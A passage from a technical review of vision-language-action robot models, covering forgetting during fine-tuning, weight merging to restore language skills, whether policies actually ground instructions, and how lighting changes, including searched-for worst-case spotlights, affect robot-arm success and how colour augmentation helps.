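which is the average drop from the success rate just after learning the task. Averaged over tasks and suites, GR00T N1.5 lost 2.7 points and π0 gained 1.6. A small policy with no pretraining lost 24.5.

Without the stored samples, the two large models lost between 56 and 76 points. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar drop on earlier tasks, from 90.8% to 16.6%, after training on only new tasks. But when π0 trained again on the full data for a forgotten task, it needed only 6% to 11% of the original training steps to recover its best score, so its weights must have kept much of what it had learned.

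The "resistant" result covers only whether a robot can still perform earlier robot tasks, because every test consisted of LIBERO tasks. A model could retain all ten tasks but lose the ability to recognise a yield sign or answer questions about a document, and the result would still hold. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* still calls the evidence thin on whether knowledge from the web survives robot training.

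Even for robot tasks, the resistance may not extend beyond familiar scenes. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment with π0 and confirmed that it forgot almost nothing in the standard scenes. They then tested the same stages of training on the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus. The average loss was 40 points in the spatial suite, 48 in the object suite, 42 in the goal suite and 16 in the suite of long tasks. Success often fell to about zero after one or two further tasks. The loss on long tasks may be smaller only because π0 rarely succeeded at them to begin with. The stored samples all came from standard scenes, so they gave π0 no practice with a moved camera or different lighting.

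Ruiz and colleagues also measured how far π0's features for a task had drifted by the end of training. The vision encoder's features had drifted hardly more in altered scenes than in standard ones. The gap was slightly larger where the model combines images and words, and largest in the action module. A probe trained to locate the gripper or the object in standard scenes failed in altered ones, but a probe trained on altered scenes often succeeded. The features apparently still contained the positions, in a form that the rest of the model had not learned to use. This evidence comes from one model and one training run, and can't show that the drift caused the failures.

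In the earlier study, however, researchers combined parts of π0 from before and after it learned a new task. The newer VLM hurt performance on the old task more than the newer action module did. The two results are compatible, because a small change in the VLM's features can do more harm than a large change later in the model. For this experiment, the researchers used only 10 stored samples per task so that there would be some forgetting to study.

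### Restoring language by merging weights

If the VLM and the robot model built on it have the same design, a developer can try to combine them after training, but simple averaging doesn't work. Aissi and colleagues found that a half-and-half mixture of PaliGemma and π0-FAST answered 21.7% of questions correctly and completed none of its LIBERO tasks.

Their own method, from November 2026, treats the effect of robot training as a sum of many separate changes. For each table of weights, they subtract PaliGemma's version from the robot model's and split the difference by singular value decomposition, a standard technique that orders the parts by size. The merged weights are

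$$W_{\text{merged}}=W_{\text{VLM}}+\sum_{k}\alpha_k\,\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each $u_k v_k^{\top}$ is one direction in which robot training changed the table, and $\sigma_k$ is the size of the change. The number $\alpha_k$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that change to keep. Setting every $\alpha_k$ to 0 gives PaliGemma, and setting them all to 1 gives the robot model. The team learned about 380,000 of these numbers and kept all the original weights fixed. The loss rewards good captions and good movements, and penalises the merged model for departing from PaliGemma's text or the robot model's actions.

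| Model | Caption overlap | Correct answers to questions | Average LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 33.6 | 53.8% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 1.2 | 9.9% | 80.0% |
| π0-FAST, merged | 18.6 | 28.9% | 71.4% |
| π0.5 | 9.4 | 8.2% | 91.3% |
| π0.5, merged | 29.5 | 48.7% | 90.2% |

Merging restored most of π0.5's lost language ability and lowered its control performance by about one point. It restored less of π0-FAST's language ability and lowered control performance by nearly nine points. When the team learned only one number per layer for π0.5, the robot completed about 4% of its tasks, so the model has to be divided more finely than by layer.

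They also tried keeping only the largest changes in each table. With the top 16, captions were already about as good as they would get, but the robot completed no tasks. It needed the top 1,024 to exceed 90% success. Good captions are unsurprising in a model that is still mostly PaliGemma, but the movement result means that robot training spreads what the model learns over a very large number of small changes. That makes it hard to protect a VLM's knowledge by reserving a few directions in the weights for movement.

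A robot may not use its restored language ability when it acts. On questions about the state of objects in robot scenes, the merged π0.5 scored 32.3%, up from 8.8% but below PaliGemma's 44.4%. The original π0.5 could already do all the LIBERO tasks. Aissi and colleagues didn't test unfamiliar objects, altered scenes or a real arm, so nobody yet knows whether a robot that can describe the yield sign again will also put the carrot on it.

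## Changed instructions and goals

A robot that has learned to "put the bowl on the plate" will usually do the same when told to "place the bowl onto the plate". But if it is told to put the bowl on the stove, which requires a different movement, it may still put the bowl on the plate. In many robot datasets, a model can guess the task from the picture alone, so training does little to teach it how the movement depends on the words.

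### Same task, other words

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested rewording and new goals separately. They wrote three paraphrases of each LIBERO instruction, for example replacing "pick up the bottle" with "grab the bottle". To change the task, they named a different target or action that also appeared in the training set, such as the bowl instead of the bottle. In another test, they kept the instruction and moved the objects. Each model had 50 attempts per task. The averages below cover all 40 tasks and are calculated from the scores on the project's *LIBERO PRO Webpage*.

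| Model | Unchanged | Reworded | Objects moved | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 97.1% | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 92.2% | 92.2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 95.7% | 20.9% | 1.1% |

Rewording the instructions lowered success rates by at most one point, while changing the task left almost no successes. The robots also moved in nearly the same way when Zhou and colleagues removed the target object or replaced the instruction with nonsense. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised movements rather than understood the tasks.

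The test itself may have contributed to the zero scores, but the gap is real. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the test with π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 after correcting how the test delivers instructions to the models. Both models still scored at least 42 points below normal when objects swapped places or the goal changed, and changes in wording or appearance always lowered scores less.

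LIBERO-Gen, introduced in *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, gives less extreme results for new combinations. π0.5, the best model tested, completed 64.0% of tasks with new spatial combinations and 21.2% with new task combinations. A robot's failure rate evidently depends on how much the new task differs from those it was trained on.

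### A picture that gives away the instruction

If a dataset has ten scenes and only one instruction for each, a policy can choose the right task every time from the image, without receiving the instruction. For example, the demonstrator always opens the cabinet when the image shows one, and always puts the carrot on the plate when it shows both.

Now add a second, equally frequent task to each scene. The carrot and plate come half the time with "put the carrot on the plate" and half the time with "push the plate to the left". A policy without words sees the same picture in both cases, so it can choose the right task at most half the time, however well it moves. In general, if $p(v)$ is the frequency of picture $v$ and $p(\ell\mid v)$ the share of its demonstrations with instruction $\ell$, the limit is

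$$\sum_v p(v)\,\max_{\ell}\,p(\ell\mid v)$$

The second task has to be reasonably common to make a difference. If it accounts for only 10% of the demonstrations in each scene, a policy that receives no instructions can still be right 90% of the time.

*LangForce* reports results that closely match this formula. In three of LIBERO's suites, each scene has a single task. A policy trained without instructions completed 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of the tasks in these suites, compared with 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for a policy with instructions. In the goal suite, ten tasks share one scene, so the limit without instructions is 10%. The policy without instructions completed 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for the policy with instructions.

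Training does little to correct this, as *LangForce* and Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, both show with an inequality from information theory. Let $H(a\mid v)$ be the average uncertainty about the right movement $a$ for somebody who sees only the picture, and $H(a\mid v,\ell)$ the uncertainty for somebody who also knows the instruction. These are the lowest losses a policy can reach without and with words, and they satisfy

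$$0\;\le\;H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)\;\le\;H(\ell\mid v)$$

The instruction can therefore reduce the loss by at most $H(\ell\mid v)$, the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. If each scene has only one instruction, this bound is zero, and ignoring the instruction does not increase the loss. If each scene has two equally frequent instructions, the bound is $\log 2\approx 0.69$, and with a 90:10 split it is about 0.33.

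The benefit can be smaller still, because a policy trains on every frame of a recording. If the arm's direction reveals the task after the first fifth of the movement, the words help only in that first fifth, and the average benefit with two equally common tasks drops from 0.69 to at most 0.14. But in use, a wrong choice at the start makes the whole attempt fail.

Xu and colleagues measured the uncertainty by training a classifier to guess the instruction from a randomly chosen frame. For LIBERO's object suite, the uncertainty was $1.6\times10^{-9}$, meaning the classifier was almost certain of the instruction. For their own simulated dataset, which had 75 instructions and several objects in each scene, it was 0.072. The classifier still typically gave the right instruction a probability of 93%, probably because many frames showed the gripper already close to its target.

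These results show that a policy can often succeed without instructions, but they don't show that ordinary policies ignore them. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". Average success was 26.3% for π0 and 46.9% for π0.5, far below their usual scores, even though the task was usually clear from the image. Either both models had been using the words in some way, or the unfamiliar command disrupted them.

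### The instruction as a key to a memorised movement

Chen, Hou and colleagues examined what robots do when they fail. They altered scenes or instructions and labelled 381 attempts by π0.5. The arm carried out the original task in 52% of attempts and another task from its training in 15%. Mixtures of familiar tasks brought the total for familiar behaviour to 69%. The arm followed the changed requirement, at least approximately, in 27% of attempts and showed no coherent movement in only 4%. GR00T N1.7 followed a familiar task in 73% of attempts and the new requirement in 14%.

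A policy that ignored the words would have no reason to switch to another learned task when the instruction changed. Chen, Hou and colleagues propose that the instruction works as a key. If $\ell_1,\ell_2,\dots$ are the training instructions and $d$ measures how different two instructions are to the model, a new instruction $\ell$ retrieves the movement that belongs to number

$$k(\ell)=\arg\min_j\,d(\ell,\ell_j)$$

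The policy then uses the camera images to adjust this movement. A policy that had learned grounding would instead find the named object in the current scene and work out a movement from there.

Tests with groceries support this account. When two products swapped places, the arm often went to the target's old place and picked up the wrong product. When the target moved by only 10 centimetres, the arm followed it. In nine trials that combined the two changes, the arm followed the wrong product to its shifted position every time, which shows that it was using the camera to track an object other than the one in the instruction.

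At every decision, the team also replaced π0.5's internal activity with activity recorded from another task's picture and instruction. The arm ended up closer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 control trials. It never completed the other task. Because the replacement activity came from both the picture and the instruction, this experiment can't isolate the effect of the instruction.

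Giving two instructions per scene forces a policy to use the words, but does not always stop it from memorising one movement for each instruction. To learn that "the carrot" means the carrot wherever it lies, the policy also needs demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements.

Chen, Hou and colleagues created demonstrations in new layouts by mirroring or shifting the LIBERO scenes and replaying the movements to match. π0.5's success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. For tests on a real arm, people recorded demonstrations in different layouts, and each model was trained on 400 demonstrations. Success at unfamiliar positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40 attempts.

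Variety alone wasn't enough. When the team mirrored the grocery scenes from front to back, the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image even though the correct movement had changed, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring left to right, or adding a shift, made the scenes distinguishable and restored performance on the original tasks.

### When rewording does harm

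If the model uses the instruction as a key to look up a task from training, rewording is harmless only as long as the new sentence is still closest to the right task's training instruction. "Grab the bottle" probably is, but a freer paraphrase may be closer to the instruction for another task.

The paraphrased instructions in LIBERO-Para show that this risk is real. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), every model trained on LIBERO's goal suite did much worse with them. One of these models was VLA-Adapter, whose design keeps changes to the VLM small. Preserving the VLM evidently doesn't ensure that the robot uses the VLM's knowledge of synonyms.

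Wang and colleagues tested six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*. The model with the best average on LIBERO-Plus came only fourth on LIBERO-Para, so a model that handles changes in the scene well won't necessarily handle new wording well.

Success on the mild paraphrases in *LIBERO-PRO* therefore can't prove that a robot understands language. A stricter test needs scenes with several possible tasks and paraphrases that differ more from the original instructions.

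### Separating what the scene suggests from what the words select

Bayes' rule splits a policy into a part that depends on the scene alone and a part that brings in the instruction:

$$\pi(a\mid v,\ell)=\frac{p(a\mid v)\;p(\ell\mid v,a)}{p(\ell\mid v)}$$

The prior $p(a\mid v)$ is the probability of each movement given only the picture. The likelihood $p(\ell\mid v,a)$ measures how well the instruction fits a movement. The denominator is the same for every movement and only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

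Suppose that a carrot and a banana lie on the table, and that in training the arm took the carrot 90% of the time. The instruction is "pick up the banana". If the model gives this instruction a likelihood of 0.99 for a movement towards the banana and 0.01 for one towards the carrot, the probability of reaching for the banana is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.99}{0.1\times0.99+0.9\times0.01}\approx0.92$$

A model that hasn't learned to distinguish the two gives the instruction the same likelihood for both movements. The likelihoods then cancel out, and the robot reaches for the carrot nine times out of ten. Training data with one instruction per scene cause this, because the model can then predict the instruction from the scene alone.

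Xu and colleagues' model, BayesVLA, learns the two parts in separate stages. For grasping, an existing model, AnyGrasp, proposes grips without receiving the instruction. A small network then uses frozen CLIP features to choose the grip that fits the instruction. For the movement after the grasp, a generator learns from half of the demonstrations without instructions. The team then adds layers that process the instructions and trains mainly those layers on the other half.

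They compared the models on a simulated pick-and-place test with 10,000 training demonstrations from 500 scenes. Each scene contained four of 25 objects.

| Model | Familiar objects | Unfamiliar objects | Unfamiliar containers | Unfamiliar objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 26% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 48% | 38% | 40% | 32% |
| BayesVLA | 84% | 56% | 60% | 46% |

When the objects were familiar, π0 often chose the wrong one, while π0.5 mostly chose correctly but then misaligned its gripper. Much of BayesVLA's lead over π0.5 may therefore come from AnyGrasp rather than a better link between words and objects. Without the separate grasping stage, BayesVLA did slightly worse than π0.5. Removing the factorisation as well made it slightly worse than π0, which is better evidence that the factorisation helps.

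BayesVLA can't make up for instructions that carry no information, though. On LIBERO-PRO's object suite, it completed 10% of the changed tasks, compared with 1% for π0.5.

*LangForce* applies the same rule within a single model. One branch predicts the movement from the picture alone, and the other from the picture and the instruction. An extra loss term rewards movement features that make the instruction easier to predict than it is from the picture alone. The success rate in SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, although 2.3 points of the gain came from a change in the network's design.

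A test with a real robot arm gives more evidence about language. The team recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene, so the robot needed the instruction to know which one to pick up. With the new training, it succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts, up from 71.

### Larger and more varied datasets

Most of this evidence comes from LIBERO, whose main suites have only ten tasks each. A robot trained on thousands of different instructions might have to use them.

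Some evidence supports this. *LangForce* also trained policies on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two large collections of recordings from real robots. The loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. *LangForce* calls these losses comparable and takes them as evidence of a shortcut, but the loss was about 60% higher without instructions, which suggests that the instructions in such data contain useful information. In Xu and colleagues' more varied dataset, π0.5 also kept most of its success when the objects were unfamiliar.

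But varied training data don't remove the problem. π0 did badly on that same dataset even with familiar objects. π0.5 was trained on data from many robots and the web before it was fine-tuned. Yet in *LangForce*'s real-world test, it picked up blocks of familiar colours in 25 of 30 attempts and a block of a new colour in only 7 of 30. The narrow fine-tuning may have undone some of the benefit of the broad training.

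*VLA-GAUGE* (2026) tested models zero-shot on tasks outside their training distribution. Average scores were in the single digits, including for linking words to objects, and were lowest (2.8%) for tasks that combine several abilities. These combined tasks are also hard to carry out, so some failures on them have causes other than language. Small datasets can explain why some scores in LIBERO fall to zero, but they are not the only reason robots fail to follow new instructions.

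### Commands in other forms

A recording can support more detailed instructions than its original label provides. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used AI models to expand about 38,000 task labels for the Bridge recordings into nearly 2 million commands. A command can name a task ("put the carrot in the pot"), a subtask ("reach for the carrot") or a motion ("move left"). It can also give the object's location as a point in the image, a trace of points for the gripper to follow, or a combination of these. The paper's "Steerable Policies" receive these commands as input, whereas VLM2VLA writes its own movements in words.

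The inequality suggests why relabelling could help even though it added no new movements. A trace leaves much less uncertainty about the next movement than a task name does, so $H(a\mid v,\ell)$ falls and the policy gains more from using the command.

In one experiment, a person watched the robot and could change the command at most once every two seconds. With all forms of command available, the robot completed nearly every task. Each form alone also worked better than naming the task. Motions were the best single form overall, but points and traces worked best for objects whose names weren't in the robot data. The policy could pick up many of these objects once the person showed it where they were, so the main obstacle was connecting the name to the object rather than moving the arm.

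The researchers then replaced the person with a fine-tuned VLM, which reasoned about the task and issued a new command every five steps. They compared this system with ordinary OpenVLA and π0.5 policies and with ECoT, a single model that reasons before it moves. The middle two columns are simple averages of the published task scores.

| System | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar object names | All tasks |
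|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 73.6% | 19.4% | 50.5% |
| π0.5 | 80.6% | 33.3% | 61.3% |
| ECoT | 90.3% | 66.7% | 77.5% |
| Steerable OpenVLA, VLM without reasoning | 69.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Steerable OpenVLA | 90.3% | 79.2% | 84.6% |
| Steerable π0.5 | 88.9% | 80.5% | 83.7% |

The ordinary policies had also trained on the varied Bridge data but still failed at most tasks with unfamiliar object names. The steerable versions succeeded about 80% of the time. Part of that gain came from the VLM's reasoning, since the version without it succeeded only 45.8% of the time. Each task with an unfamiliar object apparently had only six to nine attempts, judging by the scores, so small differences between systems mean little.

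Another test better isolates the effect of the command forms. Gemini 3.0 directed the robot through multi-step tasks, using either subtasks alone or its choice of any form except traces, which Gemini handled poorly. The robot made 64% of the possible progress with subtasks alone and 84% with the wider choice. Progress rose from 45% to 80% on the two tasks with unfamiliar objects, a hammer and a screw, but only from 72.5% to 80% on stacking pots, a behaviour that was new to the robot.

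In one attempt with subtasks alone, Gemini repeatedly sent the command to grasp the screw, but the robot kept picking up something else. Gemini could command it to drop the wrong object, but had no command for steering the gripper towards the screw. Motion commands can be ambiguous too. The robot tends to respond to "move right" by reaching for something on the right, and if a carrot and a cube are both there, it may reach for either.

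## Changes in lighting

A lamp of an unusual colour can stop one robot completely and barely affect another. The difference depends mostly on how extreme the light is, how broad the robot's training was, and whether developers altered the colours and brightness of the training images. Altering the images protects well against new lighting, but if the colours are changed too much, the robot can no longer tell a red ball from a blue one.

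### How light reaches the pixels

A colour camera records three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Each is roughly the amount of light that the lamp sends in that colour, $L_k$, times the fraction that the surface reflects, $R_k$:

$$I_k=L_k R_k,\qquad k\in\{\text{red},\text{green},\text{blue}\}$$

Take a red ball with reflectance (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Under a white lamp of strength (1, 1, 1), the camera records those same three numbers, and red is by far the strongest. Under a bluish lamp of strength (0.1, 0.2, 1.0), it records

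$$(0.1\times0.8,\;0.2\times0.1,\;1.0\times0.1)=(0.08,\;0.02,\;0.10)$$

Blue is now the strongest channel, and the word "red" no longer describes the pixels. The ball's hue has moved to 285° on the colour wheel, which is violet (red is at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°). A very dark violet ball under a white lamp would produce the same pixel values, so no model can tell the two balls apart from that pixel alone.

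Other objects in the scene can help a model identify a colour. Under the same lamp, a blue ball with reflectance (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) gives (0.01, 0.02, 0.80), a hue of 239°. The lamp reduces the hue difference between the two balls from 120° to 46°. A model could still pick the right ball by comparing the objects in the scene, but not by expecting "red" to mean certain pixel values.

Dimming a white lamp is simpler, because it multiplies all three channels by the same number and leaves the hue alone. Shadows, glare and noise complicate this:

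$$I_k=L_k\,(s\,R_k+g)+n_k$$

Here $s$ is the share of the light that isn't blocked, $g$ is the mirror-like reflection (glare) and $n_k$ is noise. A shadow darkens the ball and adds an edge to the image that isn't the edge of any object. Glare has the colour of the lamp rather than the surface. With a white lamp and $g=0.9$, the ball's values are (1.7, 1.0, 1.0), so a camera with a maximum value of 1 records pure white.

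Noise matters most in dim light. A pixel that collects $N$ photons on average varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ between frames, so cutting the light to 1% reduces the signal-to-noise ratio to 10% of its original value. Many cameras also store only 256 levels of brightness. At 1% of the light, the red ball's red, green and blue values are about 2, 0 and 0 on that scale, so the information in its green and blue channels is lost.

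Most cameras use automatic white balance to cancel the colour of the lamp. It estimates the light, for example by assuming that the picture averages to grey, and divides each channel by the estimate. With a perfect estimate, the ball under the bluish lamp returns to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), although the noise in its red channel also grows tenfold. When a wrist camera gets so close that the red ball fills the picture, the grey assumption is wrong and the correction removes some of the ball's own colour. If a bluish spotlight covers only part of the table, one correction can't suit both parts. Correcting for the spotlight turns white paper outside it orange.

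### Three encoders in a navigation robot

In *LCLA*, Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026) compared three image encoders in a simulated wheeled robot that drives to a named object, such as a chair. They first trained a driving policy that receives exact positions instead of images. With the policy and the encoders frozen, they then trained a small adapter to convert the encoder's features and the instruction into the policy's internal representation. Since the policy never receives an image, lighting can affect the robot only through the encoder and the adapter.

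The team tested the robot in a room that it had not been trained in:

| Light | CLIP | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 53.8% | 64.6% | 70.9% |
| Low | 63.9% | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| Default | 62.5% | 77.1% | 80.5% |
| High | 59.6% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Very high | 61.3% | 75.0% | 81.4% |

In Subedi and colleagues' tests, the newer encoders gave higher success rates at every light level, mainly because they started from a higher baseline. They conclude that the newer encoders are much more robust, but in very low light SigLIP 2 lost 9.6 points and SigLIP lost 12.5, while CLIP lost only 8.7. With 30 runs for each of 12 target objects, differences of around five points could be due to chance, including SigLIP 2's apparent gain in bright light.

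These moderate losses may not carry over to a robot arm. The adapter was trained on four altered copies of every image, with changes to colour, contrast and noise among others, so its training already covered degraded images. The robot also only has to stop near the chair, whereas a gripper has to get within about a centimetre of a ball.

### A spotlight over the table

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, tested how much a single spotlight can disrupt a robot arm. Their method, FLARE, adds a spotlight to the simulated scene and changes nothing else. A search program varies the light's colour, strength and shape to look for the setting that makes the arm fail and stray furthest from its usual path. For comparison, they also tested randomly chosen spotlights.

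The experiment compared two versions of SmolVLA, a small open vision-language-action model with about half a billion parameters. Both were trained on LIBERO, one with the original images and the other with images that had been strongly and randomly altered. The alterations could turn any colour into any other, remove colour, or make the picture five times darker or three times brighter. Each success rate comes from 500 attempts.

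| Task suite | Training images | Ordinary light | Random spotlight | Worst spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Original | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0% |
| Spatial | Altered | 79.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Object | Original | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Object | Altered | 89.8% | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| Long tasks | Original | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0% |
| Long tasks | Altered | 50.2% | 49.2% | 47.2% |

A random spotlight cut the first version's average success rate from 76.3% to 15.2%, so it fails even when nobody searches for the worst setting. The success rate of the version trained on altered images barely fell.

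The failures could also be dangerous, because the gripper might hit someone standing at what looks like a safe distance from its usual path. Watanabe and colleagues compared the gripper's position under the spotlight with its position at the same moment in ordinary light, counting only tasks that the robot normally completed. The largest distance between the two positions was 115.5 cm, in the suite of long tasks. In a typical failed attempt in that suite, the distance peaked at 83.8 cm.

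OpenVLA failed in much the same way. Under the spotlight condition that hurt it most, its success rate fell from 84.0% to 1.6% in the spatial suite, from 64.8% to 11.2% in the object suite and from 54.8% to 10.4% on long tasks.

### Robots that learn to disregard colour

Altering the training images seems to solve the problem until the task depends on colour. If a program rotates every training image by a random angle around the colour wheel, a red ball appears equally often in every colour, and so does a blue one. For any hue $h$,

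$$p(h\mid\text{red ball})=p(h\mid\text{blue ball})\quad\Rightarrow\quad p(\text{red ball}\mid h)=p(\text{red ball})$$

The hue of a single ball then gives no information about what to call it. When both balls are in the picture, a model could in principle still work out which is which, because a rotation keeps them in the same order around the color wheel, but this rule is much harder to learn than matching each hue to a name.

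Watanabe and colleagues first checked for this by giving the simulated robots greyscale images. The score of the model trained on original images dropped to between 0% and 10%. The model trained on altered images scored 80.1%, 90.5% and 47.8% in the three suites, about the same as in colour. This shows that the second model didn't need colour for these tasks. It may still be able to use colour, since it could have learned to work without it from training images that had little or none.

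Their test on a real arm is more convincing. The robot was told to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. The team fine-tuned π0.5 as well as SmolVLA, and tried a third kind of training, ChromaGuard, which makes the same changes to brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness but never changes the hue. The counts below, out of 80 attempts each, were calculated from the published percentages.

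| Model | Colour changes in training | Light | Succeeded | Grasped the wrong ball | Failed otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | None | Ordinary | 63 | 2 | 15 |
| SmolVLA | None | Spotlight | 17 | 14 | 49 |
| SmolVLA | All, including hue | Ordinary | 39 | 37 | 4 |
| SmolVLA | All, including hue | Spotlight | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| SmolVLA | All except hue | Ordinary | 76 | 0 | 4 |
| SmolVLA | All except hue | Spotlight | 71 | 2 | 7 |
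| π0.5 | None | Ordinary | 38 | 35 | 7 |
| π0.5 | None | Spotlight | 15 | 23 | 42 |
| π0.5 | All, including hue | Ordinary | 32 | 38 | 10 |
| π0.5 | All, including hue | Spotlight | 38 | 37 | 5 |
| π0.5 | All except hue | Ordinary | 41 | 39 | 0 |
| π0.5 | All except hue | Spotlight | 44 | 33 | 3 |

SmolVLA trained with hue changes chose the wrong ball about half the time, even in ordinary light, but rarely failed in any other way. It could still move well but no longer matched the words "red" and "blue" to the right colours. When trained without hue changes, it never grasped the wrong ball in ordinary light and did so only twice under the spotlight. The hue changes were the only difference between the two kinds of training, so they must be the cause.

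For SmolVLA trained without any colour changes, the spotlight added 12 wrong choices but 34 other failures. In a simpler task with only a red ball on the table, and so no wrong ball to choose, the spotlight reduced SmolVLA's success from 67.5% to 0% of 40 attempts and π0.5's from 77.5% to 25.0%. These drops occurred even though the arm had a wrist camera, which reduced the effect of new light in LIBERO-Plus. Missed grasps alone can't show whether recognition or movement failed. With either kind of altered training, success under the spotlight returned to 67.5% for SmolVLA and 77.5% for π0.5.

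π0.5 chose between the two balls almost at random whatever its training. Watanabe and colleagues suspect its pretraining, but that is hard to reconcile with other results. In *LangForce*'s real-robot test, for instance, it usually picked up blocks of familiar colours. Something about this particular fine-tuning may be to blame instead.

ChromaGuard's protection against coloured light is surprising, because a coloured lamp changes hue and ChromaGuard never varies hue in its training images. Part of the explanation may be that both cameras had automatic white balance switched on. Another part is that changes in brightness cause much of the harm. When the team kept brightness fixed as well as hue, success under the spotlight fell from 88.8% to 60.0%. When they kept all the changes but used only small ones for brightness and saturation, success was 45.0%. Keeping saturation fixed made almost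 no difference (87.5%). Each of these variants had only 40 attempts, but the larger gaps are too big to be chance.

ChromaGuard can make red and pink harder to tell apart because it varies saturation and brightness, and the two colours differ mainly in these rather than in hue. For example, halving the saturation of a red ball with the colour (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) gives (0.8, 0.45, 0.45), which is pink. In a test with red and pink objects, SmolVLA with ChromaGuard succeeded in 82.5% of attempts in ordinary light and 72.5% under the spotlight. In all 11 failures under the spotlight, it grasped an object of the wrong colour. It still did better than SmolVLA without altered images (65.0% and 20.0%) or with hue changes (50.0% and 37.5%). A developer whose robot has to sort ripe from unripe fruit should probably choose the range of each change with that task in mind.

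### Why other studies find smaller losses

A success rate of 0% is hard to reconcile with LIBERO-Plus, where unfamiliar lighting lowered recent models' success rates by only two points on average. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) also searched LIBERO for the lighting that lowers success most, and found much smaller losses for some models. The table shows success rates calculated from the paper's failure rates.

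| Model | Ordinary light | Random light | Worst light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 62.0% | 37.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 74.0% | 52.0% |
| UniVLA | 92.7% | 87.5% | 65.5% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 95.0% | 88.0% |

One reason is that the lighting changes differ in severity. *Eva-VLA* uses a bright spot that fades towards its edge, with no change of colour, and excludes settings that would leave the picture completely white or black. Both studies tested OpenVLA on the spatial, object and long tasks, which allows a rough comparison. Its average success was 36% under the worst bright spot and 8% under the worst coloured spotlight. On the long tasks alone, however, its success was almost the same under both, at 11% and 10%.

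The effect of lighting also depends on the model. Under the same search for the worst light, π0.5 lost 8 points and OpenVLA lost 39.5. On LIBERO-Plus's lighting changes, where OpenVLA nearly always failed, *MambaAct* (2026) reports a success rate of 95.2% for its own model. π0.5 had already trained on varied robot data, whereas the SmolVLA tested in simulation learned to produce movements from LIBERO alone, with that part of the model starting from random weights. On the real arm, π0.5 and SmolVLA learned from the same demonstrations without altered images, but only π0.5 ever succeeded with the single red ball under the spotlight.

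Training images have the clearest effect, since Watanabe and colleagues changed nothing else between their two simulated versions of SmolVLA. One version's success rate fell to 0%, while the other's dropped by at most three points. After Liu and colleagues trained π0.5 further on the worst cases they had found, its failure rate fell from 12.3% to 6.3% under the worst light but rose from 4.0% to 5.0% in ordinary scenes.

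The last difference is that Watanabe and colleagues turned on shadows and reflections in every test, including those in ordinary light. LIBERO normally leaves them out, and SmolVLA trained without them. In LIBERO-Plus, by contrast, Fei and colleagues treat shadows as one of several separate changes. This may explain why OpenVLA scored only 64.8% in the object suite in ordinary light, when it usually scores 88.4%. Its scores in the other two suites were close to normal. But shadows and reflections can't explain the total failure, because the SmolVLA model trained on altered images had never seen them either and still performed well.

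Neither search suggests that lighting is the greatest danger to a robot. Liu and colleagues also searched for the worst rotation of an object and the worst place for a distracting picture on the table. Both caused more failures than the worst lighting in all four models. π0.5 failed 86% of the time with the worst rotations and 12% of the time in the worst lighting.

### Real robots in coloured and dim light

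In *Thinking VLA*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot under blue, red, pink, green and warm-white light that covered the whole workspace. Their model, ThinkingVLA, writes a short plan and generates a picture of the next stage of the task before the robot moves. They calculated each success rate from 25 attempts under coloured light, five for each colour, or 20 attempts under ordinary light.

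| Task | ThinkingVLA, ordinary light | ThinkingVLA, coloured light | π0.5, coloured light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang up a cup | 90% | 68% | 40% |
| Place two cubes | 85% | 80% | 60% |
| Arrange lettered blocks | 90% | 48% | 32% |
| Make breakfast | 70% | 52% | 28% |
| Complete an equation with digit blocks | 90% | 68% | 56% |

Under coloured light, ThinkingVLA's average success rate fell from 85% to 63%. It fell least for placing cubes, which the robot tells apart by shape, and most for the lettered blocks. Lu and colleagues point out that the coloured light greatly changes how those blocks look, which suggests that choosing the right block was part of the difficulty. But success at hanging up a cup also fell by 22 points, and that task involves only one cup, so coloured light, like the spotlight, apparently affects more than the choice of object.

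The team speculates that the generated picture helps because the part of the model that produces it was trained on altered images, so it depends less on the colours in the camera frame. Another model that predicts images, UP-VLA, had the lowest average, 12%, but it was already weak on the two longest tasks in ordinary light.

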